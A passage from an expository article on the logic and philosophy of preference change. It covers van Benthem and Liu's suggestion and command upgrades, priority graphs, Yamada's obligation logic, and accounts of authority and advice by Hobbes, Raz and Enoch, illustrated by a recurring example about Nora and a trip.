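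She no longer knows how the actual world compares with the others, but only because she doesn't know which world is actual. The links are the same whichever world is actual, so she isn't unsure about the ordering itself. She also still knows every true sentence that begins with U, since such sentences describe the whole model. Van Benthem and Liu's conclusion that she no longer knows what she prefers is therefore a little strong.

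For agents who should always know what they prefer, van Benthem and Liu propose changing the upgrade so that it deletes similar links at worlds the agent cannot tell apart. They want to protect the principle that whenever ⟨pref⟩φ is true, the agent knows it, but this principle is too demanding for these models. Van Benthem and Liu show that it holds only if u ≤ t whenever s ≤ t and Nora cannot tell s from u. Since s ≤ s always holds, taking t to be s gives u ≤ s for every world u that she cannot tell from s. Exchanging u and s gives s ≤ u. She would therefore have to be indifferent between any two worlds she could not tell apart, so if she were unsure about the weather, she could not prefer one kind of weather to another. The sleeper who prefers sleep breaks the principle even before the suggestion is made, so the upgrade is hardly at fault for failing to preserve it.

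### Working out the effect beforehand

To reason about advice, van Benthem and Liu add sentences of the form ⟨♯φ⟩ψ, which means that ψ is true once the agent has taken the suggestion that φ. They then give axioms that relate what is true after a suggestion to what was true before it. The most important one is about preference:

⟨♯φ⟩⟨pref⟩ψ ↔ (¬φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩⟨♯φ⟩ψ) ∨ ⟨pref⟩(φ ∧ ⟨♯φ⟩ψ)

The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and ↔ stand for "not", "and", "or" and "exactly if". The axiom means that, after the suggestion, some world at least as good as this one has ψ exactly if at least one of two conditions holds beforehand. The first is that φ is false here and some world at least as good as this one will have ψ after the suggestion. The second is that some world at least as good as this one has φ and will have ψ after the suggestion. The two conditions correspond to the two ways a link can survive, by starting at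 a world without φ or by ending at a world with φ. The axiom has "will have ψ after the suggestion" rather than "has ψ" because ψ may be about preferences, in which case the suggestion could change whether it is true.

Take the suggestion of a trip, and let ψ be "Nora is at home". The suggestion doesn't change where she is in any world, so the axiom becomes

⟨♯trip⟩⟨pref⟩home ↔ (home ∧ ⟨pref⟩home) ∨ ⟨pref⟩(trip ∧ home)

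Nora cannot be travelling and at home at once, so the part after "or" is never true. If she is at home in this world, ⟨pref⟩home is true automatically, so the formula reduces to "home". This means that after the suggestion, some world at least as good as this one has Nora at home exactly if she is at home in this one. The table of four worlds gives the same answer, since no link from a trip to an evening at home remains. Likewise, after the suggestion in favour of waking, ⟨pref⟩asleep is true exactly if the sleeper is asleep, so to know it she would have to know that she was asleep.

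The other axioms are simpler. A suggestion does not change the basic facts. A negation is true after the suggestion exactly if the negated sentence is false after it, and "ψ and χ" is true after it exactly if both ψ and χ are. Sentences that begin with E or U work in the same way, since the suggestion adds and removes no worlds. Nora knows ψ after the suggestion exactly if she knows now that ψ will be true after it, so she learns nothing about the world from the suggestion itself. If her friend has also seen the forecast, the logician has to add the forecast as a separate piece of news.

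Each axiom moves the suggestion operator one step further into a sentence. Applying the axioms repeatedly leaves the operator in front of basic facts, where one can drop it. Every sentence about what will be true after a piece of advice is therefore equivalent to a sentence, often much longer, about what is true now. Logicians call such axioms reduction axioms.

They make the logic complete, which means that every sentence true at every world of every model can be proved from the axioms. Logicians already had complete axioms for knowledge and preference without suggestions. To prove a sentence about suggestions, one translates it into a sentence without them, proves that, and translates back. The logic is also decidable, which means that a mechanical procedure can determine in a finite time whether any given sentence is true in every model. One translates the sentence and then uses the existing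 procedure for the simpler language.

The axioms also show what happens to preferences that the friend never mentioned. Suppose Nora prefers fine weather to rain in the optimist's sense, so that for every wet world there is a fine one at least as good. Van Benthem and Liu derive a further condition that decides whether this preference survives the suggestion of a trip, namely that for every wet trip there is a fine trip at least as good. Nora's ordering meets this condition, so she still prefers fine weather. If the only fine world at least as good as some wet trip had been an evening at home, her friend's advice to travel would have ended that preference.

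Van Benthem and Liu show that one can compute the reduction axioms for a suggestion rule directly from its definition of the new links, as long as the definition uses only four operations: following an old link, checking whether a sentence is true, doing one thing after another, and choosing between alternatives. Someone who thinks people take advice differently can therefore write down another such rule and obtain another complete logic.

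### Regret

Suppose Nora takes her friend's suggestion and then hears that a strike has cancelled the trains. She now wants a trip that she knows she won't have. Let p be "Nora takes the trip". Van Benthem and Liu describe regret by the sentence ⟨pref⟩p ∧ K¬p, which means that Nora takes the trip in some world at least as good as this one, and she knows that she doesn't take it in this one.

Whether the sentence can ever be true depends on how one models the news. In the standard logic of announcements, learning that p is false deletes every world in which p is true. Nora's model then contains only the world in which she stays at home. She has nothing to regret, because the model no longer includes a world in which she takes the trip. Van Benthem and Liu call people like this realists.

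The alternative is to keep all the worlds and cut the knowledge relation instead, so that no world with p is connected to a world without it. Step by step, the story then goes like this:

1. At first Nora is indifferent and doesn't know whether she will go, so s ≤ t, t ≤ s and s ~ t.
2. She takes the suggestion, which deletes t ≤ s. She now prefers the trip.
3. She hears about the strike, which cuts s ~ t. She is in s and knows it, but the link s ≤ t is still there.

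The two methods differ only in how they treat preference. Once Nora knows that she is not in t, her knowledge is the same whether t has been removed or is merely out of reach, but the second method also lets her rank outcomes that she knows are impossible. Van Benthem gives the example of a man who would rather march in the Roman army than be a peaceful academic, although he knows that he never will. One can also argue for comparing only the worlds that are still possible as far as the agent knows, and *Deontic Logic and Preference Change* describes an operator that does so.

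The sentence for regret is slightly too weak. "At least as good" includes "equally good", so the sentence would also be true if Nora had never heard the suggestion, was still indifferent, and then learned of the strike, even though she would have nothing to regret. Regret requires a strictly better world, and van Benthem and Liu's later paper has an operator for that. Without her friend's suggestion, the strike would have left Nora no worse off in her own eyes. After the suggestion, it leaves her worse off, so the advice makes the regret possible.

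There is a slip in the published axioms at just this point. One of them relates preferences after an announcement to preferences before it. If φ! is the announcement that φ, in the version that cuts the knowledge relation, the axiom reads

⟨φ!⟩⟨pref⟩ψ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩⟨φ!⟩ψ

But ⟨φ!⟩ψ can be true only in worlds where φ is true, since an announcement must be truthful. If φ is "there is no trip" and ψ is "there is a trip", the right-hand side requires a world where both are true, so nobody could regret anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix M* contains the same mistake. Replacing the final ⟨φ!⟩ψ with (⟨φ!⟩ψ ∨ ⟨¬φ!⟩ψ) corrects it by also covering the worlds where φ is false. Van Benthem and Liu make this change in their axiom for E, and their argument for completeness then works.

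### What the rule leaves out

Since the ordering contains no strengths of preference, a suggestion deletes a strong preference as easily as a weak one. If one of Nora's possible trips ends with a broken leg, taking her friend's advice also deletes her preference for a quiet evening over that trip. No sensible person takes advice this way. Van Benthem also grants that these logics have no equivalent of expected value. After the suggestion, Nora cannot compare a wet trip with an evening at home, and when she decides whether to go, the model has no way to take into account that a good forecast makes a wet trip unlikely.

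Making the advice more specific to avoid the broken leg has odd effects of its own. Suppose the friend says, "If it's fine, take the trip." The simplest way to turn this into a sentence φ is "either it rains or Nora travels", which is false only on a fine evening at home. Taking the suggestion then deletes the links to the fine evening at home from the wet evening at home and from the wet trip. Nora was indifferent to the weather when she stayed in, but now she prefers a wet evening at home to a fine one, perhaps because she would feel that she had wasted the sunshine. She has also stopped preferring a fine evening at home to a wet trip, even though her friend never recommended travelling in the rain.

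The upgrade also does not settle whether a change of preference is only new information. Van Benthem repeats Liu's example of a buyer who is indifferent between a house near a park and a house in town, then learns that a freeway will run past the park and comes to prefer the house in town. With two worlds, one for each house, a logician can model the change as a suggestion that deletes a link. With four worlds, one for each house with and without the freeway, the logician can model it as an announcement that removes the two worlds without a freeway and leaves the ordering of the others alone. Both models give the same result, but one could try to tell them apart by asking the buyer which house would be better if the freeway plan fell through. If the buyer still says "neither", the four-world model is the better description.

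The largest omission is an explanation of why Nora listens. The logic requires announcements to be true but puts no condition on suggestions, and the upgrade is the same whether the advice comes from an old friend or from a stranger selling train tickets. Van Benthem admits that "suggestion" is only an informal name for the operation, not an analysis of suggestions. Yamada's distinction between a command and its effect on the hearer would help with advice too, because one could then say that the friend has given advice without implying that an upgrade follows.

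Van Benthem and Liu set aside authority and reliability because they see these as part of the difference between real events and the idealised changes in their models. Liu (2008), in *Changing for the Better*, later modelled the reasons behind preferences, but she holds that logic prescribes no single way for agents to adjust their preferences. Velázquez-Quesada, in *Reliability-Based Preference Dynamics*, lets agents rank one another by reliability. When they all announce their preferences at once, each agent revises her own based on that ranking. Because the ranking is given at the start, we can work out what Nora will come to prefer if she trusts her friend more than herself, but not whether he has earned that trust.

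## How obeying a command changes an ordering of outcomes

A suggestion only deletes preferences, so it can't make Nora prefer a trip she doesn't want, but an order is meant to. Suppose Nora would now rather stay at home than take even a fine trip, and the director of the relief organisation she works for orders her to go. If she accepts the order, she should come to prefer going. Logicians have proposed several upgrades that might produce this change, but the simplest one fails.

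### Adding links

The simplest upgrade keeps all the old links and adds one from every world without φ to every world with φ. If ≤* is the new ordering, then

s ≤* t exactly if s ≤ t, or φ is false at s and true at t.

The upgrade adds a link in favour of going and keeps Nora's existing links. If she could not compare going with staying, she now prefers going. If she preferred staying, she now has a link in each direction and is indifferent. If she was already indifferent, the order has no effect.

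This upgrade can also make a transitive ordering intransitive. Take three worlds: an evening at home, a fine trip and a wet trip. Before the order, Nora ranks them in that order, with home best, so the links are

wet trip ≤ fine trip, fine trip ≤ home, wet trip ≤ home.

The command to travel adds home ≤ fine trip and home ≤ wet trip. The ordering now contains both fine trip ≤ home and home ≤ wet trip, so transitivity requires fine trip ≤ wet trip. That link is missing because Nora still strictly prefers to travel in fine weather. Adding it would restore transitivity but leave her indifferent between all three worlds, so the command to travel would have stopped her caring whether it rained on the way.

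Van Benthem and Liu give a reduction axiom for this upgrade, but having such an axiom does not guarantee that an upgrade produces a transitive ordering.

### Moving every trip to the top

For strong commands, van Benthem and Liu use an upgrade that deletes links as well as adding them. It makes every world with φ strictly better than every world without φ, and it keeps the old order inside each of the two groups:

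s ≤* t exactly if φ is false at s and true at t, or φ has the same truth value at both and s ≤ t.

Logicians call this upgrade lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Nora now looks first at whether an outcome is a trip, and uses her old ordering only to compare two trips or two evenings at home. She therefore ranks a fine trip first, a wet trip second, and an evening at home last.

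The new ordering is always transitive if the old one was. Suppose that s ≤* t and t ≤* u. After the upgrade, no link runs from a world with φ to a world without it. So if φ is true at s, it is true at all three worlds, and if φ is false at u, it is false at all three. In both cases, s is linked to u because the old ordering was transitive. In the remaining case, φ is false at s and true at u, and the upgrade supplies the link. A connected ordering also stays connected, so if utilities could represent Nora's preferences before the command, they still can.

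The drawback of the lexicographic upgrade is that it doesn't account for how bad a trip might be. A suggestion deleted Nora's preference for a quiet evening over a trip that ends in a broken leg. The upgrade reverses that preference, so she now prefers the trip that ends in a broken leg to the quiet evening.

### Moving only the best trips

A conservative upgrade moves only the best of the φ-worlds to the top and leaves everything else where it was. It has the same effect as a lexicographic upgrade with "this is one of the best trips" in place of "this is a trip", so it too preserves transitivity. The different upgrades change Nora's ordering as follows:

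| | Nora's ordering, best first |
|---|---|
| Before the order | Home, fine trip, wet trip |
| Suggestion | Fine trip above wet trip, with home comparable to neither |
| Adding links | Not transitive |
| Lexicographic | Fine trip, wet trip, home |
| Conservative | Fine trip, home, wet trip |

Van Benthem and Liu (2010), in *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences*, interpret the conservative upgrade as a milder command, which preserves more of the hearer's original ordering. The difference matters when the best way of complying is no longer possible. If it is certain to rain, Nora still wants to go after a lexicographic upgrade, but would rather stay at home after a conservative one.

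Neither upgrade suits every command. If the director wants Nora to deliver medicine, she should go even in the rain. If he only thinks that his staff need some sunshine, she needn't go when it rains. He might say "take the trip" in either case, so Nora has to know the purpose of the command to tell how to change her preferences.

### Two orders that conflict

Suppose the director orders Nora to go on the trip and her doctor orders her to stay at home. This simple example has only two worlds, the trip and the evening at home, and Nora starts out indifferent between them.

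If she treats both orders as suggestions, the director's order deletes the link that favours staying and the doctor's order deletes the link that favours going. No link remains between the two options, so she can't compare them, whoever spoke first. Van Benthem and Liu note that such a pair of suggestions is consistent, though it has strange effects. They leave open which sequences of suggestions keep a connected ordering connected.

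If she uses the lexicographic upgrade, she prefers the trip after hearing the director and the evening at home after hearing the doctor. Had the doctor spoken first, she would have ended up preferring the trip, since the most recent command always takes precedence. When two commands directly contradict each other, the earlier one has no effect on her final ordering, because neither upgrade changes how she ranks one trip against another or one evening at home against another.

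An earlier command can survive as a fallback if it is compatible with the later one. Suppose the director tells Nora "take the trip" and then "finish the accounts". Nora now ranks doing both first, then finishing the accounts without travelling, then travelling without finishing the accounts, and doing neither last. If she has time for only one, she will finish the accounts, only because the director mentioned them last.

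Van Benthem and Liu think this gives too much weight to the latest instruction. They point out that in practice people often resolve such conflicts according to the speakers' relative authority.

### Ranking the sources

To keep track of authority, one has to record the reasons behind an ordering as well as the ordering itself. Liu does this with priority graphs, which adapt earlier work by Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens. A priority graph is a set of criteria, such as "Nora takes the trip", some of which outrank others. It produces an ordering of worlds by this rule:

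s ≤ t exactly if, for every criterion that s meets and t does not, there is a higher-ranked criterion that t meets and s does not.

When the criteria are ranked in a single line from highest to lowest, the agent finds the highest criterion on which two worlds differ and prefers the world that meets it. Van Benthem and Liu suggest that the criteria can stand for a hierarchy of laws, or for people with different degrees of authority.

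Suppose Nora starts with three criteria. The highest is to obey the law, which currently forbids travel through a flooded valley. The second is to follow her mother's instruction to visit her sister. The lowest is to keep her own resolution to spend little money. The organisation pays for work trips, so they cost her nothing.

| | Legal | Sees sister | Costs little | Work trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
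| Visit to sister | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Evening at home | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Trip by train | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trip through the valley | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Before the director says anything, the last column doesn't count. The visit to her sister is best, because the three legal outcomes differ first on whether she sees her sister. The evening at home and the train trip meet the same criteria, so she is indifferent between them. The trip through the valley is worst. The director then orders her to take a work trip, and the effect depends on where the new criterion goes:

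| Place of "work trip" in the graph | Nora's ordering, best first |
|---|---|
| Not in the graph | Visit, then train trip and home equally, then valley trip |
| At the top | Train trip, valley trip, visit, home |
| At the bottom | Visit, train trip, home, valley trip |
| Just below the law | Train trip, visit, home, valley trip |

Putting a new criterion at the top always has the same effect as the lexicographic upgrade, and makes Nora prefer an illegal trip through a flood to an evening at home. A criterion added at the bottom only breaks ties. One outcome is then strictly better than another if and only if it was strictly better before, or the two were equal and only the first meets the new criterion. Placed there, the director's order settles Nora's choice between the train and an evening at home, but she would still rather see her sister. Most employers would probably expect their orders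 to rank just below the law.

On this account, taking a suggestion adds a criterion to the hearer's others, just as obeying a command does. The only difference is that she has not decided how much the suggestion counts against her other reasons.

Ranking the sources also makes the order in which they speak irrelevant. If the director outranks the doctor, "Nora travels" goes above "Nora stays at home" in the graph, and she prefers the trip whichever of them she heard first. The doctor's criterion never decides between two worlds, because any two that differ on whether she stays at home also differ on whether she travels. If neither source outranks the other, she again can't compare travelling with staying at home. Who should outrank whom depends on what makes an authority legitimate, and the graph doesn't determine this.

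The graph also makes it possible to withdraw an order. One graph might contain only the director's "Nora travels", and another might also have the doctor's "Nora stays at home" below it. Both produce the same ordering, with every trip above every evening at home. If the director cancels the order, Nora deletes the top criterion. With the first graph she becomes indifferent, and with the second she prefers to stay at home. Liu observes that, because the same ordering can lead to either result, no operation on orderings corresponds to deleting the top of a graph.

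A preference that Nora acquires this way is derived, because it rests on her wish to obey the director. Van Benthem and Liu sum up such cases with the line "The king's whim is my law". The director's own preference for the same outcome may be fundamental.

Liu proved that for any transitive ordering, some priority graph produces it. This makes the method very general, but it also means one can always find criteria that fit an agent's preferences, even if those criteria are not her actual reasons. Van Benthem and Liu concede that this may look like mere rationalisation. The result also requires a language rich enough to state the criteria. *Bringing Belief Base Change into Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) points out that if the same basic facts hold in two worlds, no sentence about those facts is true in one and false in the other, so no graph built from such sentences can rank one world above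 the other.

### Obligation without a change of heart

These upgrades all assume that Nora accepts the order. Yamada (2007), in *Acts of Commanding and Changing Obligations*, models what an order does whether or not the hearer accepts it. In his example, you are reading in an office that has reached 30 degrees, and your boss orders you to open the window. You could still turn on the air conditioner instead, or ignore the heat and go on reading, but you would now be going against an obligation. Refusing doesn't cancel the order, because if it did, nobody could ever disobey one.

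Yamada's separation of duties from desires rests on a distinction that the philosopher J. L. Austin drew. An illocutionary act, such as ordering or warning, is something a speaker does in saying something, and it is complete once it has its conventional effect. For an order, that effect is an obligation. A perlocutionary act, such as persuading or alarming, requires an effect on somebody's thoughts, feelings or actions. Following Austin, Yamada (2010) notes in *Scorekeeping and Dynamic Logics of Speech Acts* that one can say "I warn you that" but not "I convince you that".

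In Yamada's model, an arrow from world s to world t means that t is compatible with everything Nora is obligated to do in s. She is obligated to bring about φ if φ is true in every world that an arrow from her own world reaches. A command to bring about φ deletes every arrow that ends in a world where φ is false. This creates the obligation, except in some cases where φ is itself about her obligations or permissions. The command doesn't change the basic facts or her options.

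Yamada argues that an order that seems to create a permission as well as an obligation need not add new arrows to the model. Yamada discusses a soldier who may not fire until the captain gives the order. The order seems to add an arrow to a world in which the soldier fires. But according to Yamada, the earlier rule only forbade firing without an order. A world in which the soldier fires on command was already compatible with his obligations, so the model already had an arrow to it.

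The same deletion rule would not work for preferences, because it would delete even the link from Nora's evening at home to itself. The evening would then no longer be at least as good as itself. Obligation arrows don't have to form an ordering, so the rule doesn't cause this problem for them.

Yamada's 2008 logic combines the rule for obligations with van Benthem and Liu's suggestion upgrade for preferences. The two operations are independent, so just after Nora is ordered to travel, she can have a duty to go even though, for every world in which she travels, there is one at least as good in which she doesn't. Her preferences change only if the suggestion upgrade is applied as well. Since a suggestion can't make her want to travel if she preferred to stay at home, the lexicographic upgrade would be a better model of an order that succeeds in changing what she wants.

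Conflicting orders cause a different problem for obligations. If the boss orders you to open the window and then orders you to keep it shut, the two commands together delete every arrow. Since the arrows then reach no worlds, every sentence is trivially true in all the worlds they reach, and you are obligated to do everything.

Orders can also clash by accident. In another of Yamada's examples, your boss orders you to attend a conference in São Paulo, and your political guru orders you to join a demonstration in Tokyo on the same day. You could obey either order, but no transport is fast enough for you to obey both. Yamada gives each authority a separate set of arrows, so that you have one obligation to your boss and another to your guru. The model then describes your dilemma without implying that you must do everything, but it does not determine which order you should obey.

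A reviewer of Yamada's 2008 paper points out that this remedy works only if the conflicting orders come from different authorities. If one boss gives you two contradictory orders, you are still obligated to do everything. The reviewer also calls Austin's theory dubious and finds the logic more interesting without it. The logic can stand without the theory because it needs only the assumption that a person can have an obligation without the matching desire.

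### Reading obligations off the best worlds

Obligations can also come from an ordering. In a long-standing definition from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, φ is obligatory if it is true in all the best worlds, where a world is best if no other world is strictly preferable to it. In 1969, Bengt Hansson extended this definition to conditional obligations, so that φ is obligatory given ψ if φ is true in all the worlds that are best among those where ψ is true.

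Under this definition, Nora is obliged to travel after a lexicographic or a conservative upgrade, because the fine trip is then the only best world. After a suggestion, the fine trip and the evening at home both count as best, because no world is strictly better than either. Neither going nor staying is then obligatory, which is how a suggestion ought to differ from a command. If a fine trip is impossible, Nora is still obliged to travel after the lexicographic upgrade, but after the conservative one she is obliged to stay at home.

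Looking only at the best worlds is one of several ways to turn a ranking of worlds into a judgement about kinds of outcome. Logicians call turning a ranking into such a judgement "lifting", and it is the subject of *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (2026).

An ordering also guides people who have already broken a rule. In a well-known puzzle by James Forrester, the law forbids Smith to murder Jones but also requires that, if he does, he do it gently. Van Benthem and Liu represent this law by a priority graph with "no murder" at the top and "if there is a murder, it is gentle" below it. In the resulting ordering, the best worlds contain no murder, and the best worlds with a murder are those where it is gentle, so both obligations hold. Yamada's arrows can't represent the second obligation, because after the order not to murder they lead only to worlds without a murder. Yamada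 acknowledges that the simple deontic logic he uses is known to handle conditional obligations badly. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) also uses priority graphs to explain where the ordering behind obligations comes from.

Van Benthem and Liu suggest that the ordering can reflect the preferences of a moral authority or lawgiver, which match the agent's own only when her duties and inclinations happen to coincide. If the ordering were Nora's own, she would have had an obligation to stay at home even before the director spoke, merely because she liked it there. The director's command changes the official ordering as soon as he gives it, but Nora's own ordering changes only if she adopts his criterion, and she may rank it lower than he would like.

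## When advice or authority is a reason to change one's preferences

If Nora listens to her friend or her director, a logician can work out her new preference ordering. Whether she should listen is a separate question, and the answer may differ for the two men even if both say "Take the trip." Thomas Hobbes complained in *Leviathan* (1651) that people confuse commands with advice, which he called counsel, because speakers use the imperative for both.

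### Command and counsel

Hobbes defines commanding as telling someone to do something "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", and counselling as telling them to do it because it benefits them. "Steal not" is a command, since the reason to obey is that God wills it, while "Sell all thou hast; give it to the poor" is counsel, since the reason to follow it is that whoever does so will receive treasure in heaven.

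A person can be obliged to obey a command, for instance because he has promised to, but Hobbes argued that he cannot be obliged to take advice, because the harm from ignoring it is his own. If he promises to follow the advice, it becomes a command.

Hobbes also thought that commanders always seek their own benefit, because everyone's will aims at some good to himself. That seems wrong about a father who orders his child out of the road. But the distinction between command and advice doesn't depend on that claim, because the father still offers his say-so as the reason, whereas an adviser points to a benefit that the hearer can check.

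Advice changes a person's preferences by drawing on what they already want. If the friend tells Nora that mountain air will cure her cough, and she wants to be rid of it, her new preference for the trip derives from that want. A command can bind her without affecting her wants.

Hobbes thought that a trustworthy adviser should have no interests that conflict with the hearer's, should reason plainly instead of stirring up passions, and should have long experience of the matter. He distrusted exhortation, or "counsel vehemently pressed", because he thought that people who urge so hard must want something for themselves. This suspicion is reasonable when the adviser is a salesman, but too cynical when someone begs a friend to stop drinking.

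### What an order replaces

It is hard to see how a rational person could do well to obey a commander who offers no reason but his will. Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is roughly that a legitimate authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. Suppose the director orders Nora to take a crate of medicine on Monday's train to a town up the valley.

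The order gives her what philosophers call a content-independent reason. She has a reason to go on Monday because the director said Monday, and if he had said Tuesday she would have had the same kind of reason to go on Tuesday. But an order to rob the other passengers would give her no reason to do it. Her friend's advice about the mountain air, though, gives her a reason only if the air is good for coughs.

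Raz holds that the order also gives her an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. His example is Colin, who has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's education. The cost of a school is a reason for or against choosing it, but Colin's promise is a reason not to act on the cost.

Excluding a reason differs from outranking it. In a priority graph with "good for the son" above "cheap", Colin would still choose the cheaper of two schools that are equally good for his son. If he keeps his promise strictly, he can't use cost even to break that tie. To model the promise, one would have to delete "cheap" from the graph. Noam Gur accepts that there can be reasons about reasons, but denies that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely.

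The pre-emption thesis is that an authority's order replaces some of the hearer's other reasons rather than being added to them. Suppose Nora gives the town's need for medicine a weight of 6 in favour of going, and the expense 3 and her tiredness 4 against it. Her total is −1, so she would stay. The director has weighed the same three considerations and decided that she should go. If she adds his order to her total as another reason to go, she counts the town's need twice. She should instead replace all three considerations with his verdict. Her sister's wedding is also on Monday, and she should still weigh it because the director didn't know about it.

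Daniel Star has another explanation of pre-emption, based on the idea that a reason to do something is evidence that one ought to do it. Evidence can mistakenly be counted twice. If a doctor diagnoses a fracture from an X-ray, for example, the patient should not treat the X-ray and the diagnosis as two independent signs that the leg is broken.

Raz's normal justification thesis can explain why Nora should trust the director's weighing over her own. According to the thesis, the usual way to show that he has authority over her is to show that she would comply better with the reasons that apply to her by following his orders than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Suppose that over a hundred past deliveries the director made the right decision 80 times, and Nora would have made it 70 times. They disagreed about 30 deliveries, and he was right about 20 of those. She would have done the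 right thing 80 times if she had always obeyed him, but only 70 times if she had overruled him whenever they disagreed.

These figures support ignoring her ordinary doubts, but not necessarily all of them. Suppose that in six of the disagreements she was certain he had blundered, and she was right in five of them. If she had overruled him only in those six, she would have done the right thing 84 times.

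Raz adds that someone can have authority only over matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might pick a better husband for Nora than she would, but still have no authority over whom she marries.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Stephen Darwall (2011) objects that the normal justification thesis gives the wrong kind of reasons. If Nora has a friend who is brilliant with money, she would do better to follow his instructions, and may be foolish not to. But he has no right to her obedience, and she would not wrong him by investing badly. Darwall agrees that a real authority's orders pre-empt other reasons, but he thinks they do so because people are accountable to the authority. The objection seems right about what Nora owes the director. It matters less if she only wants to know whether she would do well to follow him.

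Raz's account concerns what Nora has reason to do and doesn't require her to want anything new. She can comply fully while wishing she were in bed. If she also wants to do whatever she has most reason to do, the order may lead her to prefer going, but that preference is derived from the more general one.

### Reasons that were there already

David Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law* (2011), asks how one person can give another a reason. One way, which he calls epistemic reason-giving, is to point out a reason the other person already has. For example, if a colleague is about to make an ugly scene, you might remind him how it would affect the department.

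One can also change the facts so that an existing reason applies. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a reason to buy less of it, because they already had a reason to save money. Enoch says that she triggers that reason.

Requests and commands seem to create new reasons. In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), Enoch imagines asking someone to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't much interest her. She had no reason to read it before he asked, and now she has one. He calls this robust reason-giving and argues that it is a special case of triggering.

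Enoch's argument starts from the fact that, even before a man asks a colleague to read his draft, it is true that she would have a reason to read it if he asked. Something must explain why asking gives her a reason when announcing "The draft I am working on is really cool!" does not. Enoch considers two explanations, which he takes from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. One is that she already had a general reason to do what he asks, within limits. The other is that her having a reason just consists in his asking, as some believers hold that having an obligation just is being commanded by God. Enoch finds this somewhat plausible for God but not at all for a colleague with a draft, so he accepts the first explanation.

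Robust reason-giving differs from other reason-giving in what the speaker intends. He intends to give the hearer a reason, intends her to recognise this, and intends the reason to depend on her recognising it. The grocer need not intend any of this. If the colleague reads the draft only to stay on good terms with the head of department, who overheard the request, then the request has not worked as Enoch meant it to.

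A speaker with the right intentions can still fail to give a reason robustly. In an example Enoch takes from David Estlund, the young son of a brutal dictator orders you to do something, and if you refuse, his father will punish innocent people. You have a reason to comply, and the boy meant you to have one. But the reason he triggered was your reason to protect the innocent, not a reason to do as he says.

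On Enoch's view, then, the director's order triggers a reason Nora already had, perhaps since she signed her contract, to go where the organisation lawfully sends her. This is compatible with much of what Raz says. Enoch takes Raz's service conception to be an account of which such reasons exist, and so of whose orders can succeed.

Enoch is concerned only with normative reasons, which justify an action, and not with motivating reasons, which lead someone to act. So Nora can have a reason to go without wanting to. Her preferences can change in a closely parallel way, though. If she already preferred going to staying on the supposition that the director ordered it, then the order tells her that the condition holds, and she comes to prefer going by classical conditioning. The telephone call affected the guest who was choosing between red and white wine in the same way. If she had no such conditional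 preference, triggering a reason won't make her want to go.

Daniel Weltman, in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, defends the simpler view that a request creates no reasons and only reveals relevant information, such as what the speaker wants. He argues that this view handles insincere requests better. If a host begs you to stay another hour but is longing to go to bed, the request seems to give you no reason to stay. The view fits advice best and is less convincing for orders, since Nora's duty to deliver the medicine doesn't seem to depend on how much the director cares whether she does.

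### An adviser whose utilities are unknown

Suppose that Nora has a month's leave and thinks her friend is a much better judge than she is of how she should spend it. If she knew what utility he would give each option, she could adopt his figures as her own. If she doesn't know them, she can adopt their expected value. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the utilities he might have, and p₁, p₂ and so on her probabilities for them. Her new utility for an outcome x is then

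u(x) = p₁u₁(x) + p₂u₂(x) + …

She thinks it equally likely that he is adventurous or domestic in what he values for her:

| | If adventurous (0.5) | If domestic (0.5) | Nora's new utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Visit to sister | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Nora should visit her sister, although her friend certainly doesn't rank that first. If she doesn't know which of two extremes he would recommend, it can be sensible for her to choose something that neither of his possible rankings puts last.

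But the result depends on a choice of scale. Doubling all of the friend's utilities would change none of his own choices, even among gambles, yet doubling either column changes Nora's decision:

| Nora's new utility | Scales as above | Adventurous scale doubled | Domestic scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 5 | **10** | 5 |
| Visit to sister | **5.5** | 7.5 | 9 |
| Stay at home | 5 | 5 | **10** |

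Each option comes first under one of the three ways of matching the scales. Adding a constant to a column would make no difference, because it would raise all three averages equally. The result depends on how large a gap on one scale is compared with a gap on the other. No one could learn this from the friend's choices, since he has only one of the two rankings.

The first table matches the scales by giving the best option in each column 10 and the worst 0, so the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose Nora adds a month in hospital. The adventurous friend would rate it at −10, as far below staying at home as the trip is above it, while the domestic friend thinks it no worse than the trip. Rescaling the adventurous column to run from 0 to 10 gives the trip 10, the visit 7, home 5 and the hospital 0. The domestic column doesn't change. The averages are now 5 for the trip, 7 for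 the visit and 7.5 for home, so adding an option that Nora would never choose leads her to stay at home.

She could instead look for something she is sure matters equally to him on either ranking, such as a bad toothache, and measure the other gaps against it. If the gap between his best and worst options equals five toothaches when he is adventurous and ten when he is domestic, she should double the domestic scale. But she has to assume that a toothache matters as much to a domestic person as to an adventurous one, and she can't confirm that from his choices either.

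His advice reduces the problem. Suppose he would say "Take the trip" with probability 0.9 if he were adventurous and 0.1, out of politeness, if he were domestic. When he says it, her probability that he is adventurous rises from 0.5 to 0.9. On the original scales, the trip is now worth 9, the visit 4.3 and home 1. Another option would overtake the trip only if the domestic scale were nearly eight times as large.

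If a man selling train tickets had said the same words, she would have learned nothing about his values, because he would say them regardless of what he thought was good for her. Her probabilities would have stayed at 0.5. This is why Hobbes's condition about conflicts of interest matters, and it applies to hawkers and brochures too.

Nora's new preference is derived from her wish to spend the month well and her belief that her friend knows how. The rule also avoids two faults of the suggestion upgrade, since it takes account of how strong each preference is and makes any two outcomes comparable. If she trusts him only partly, she can include her own utilities as another column, but she also has to match her scale to his.

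### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

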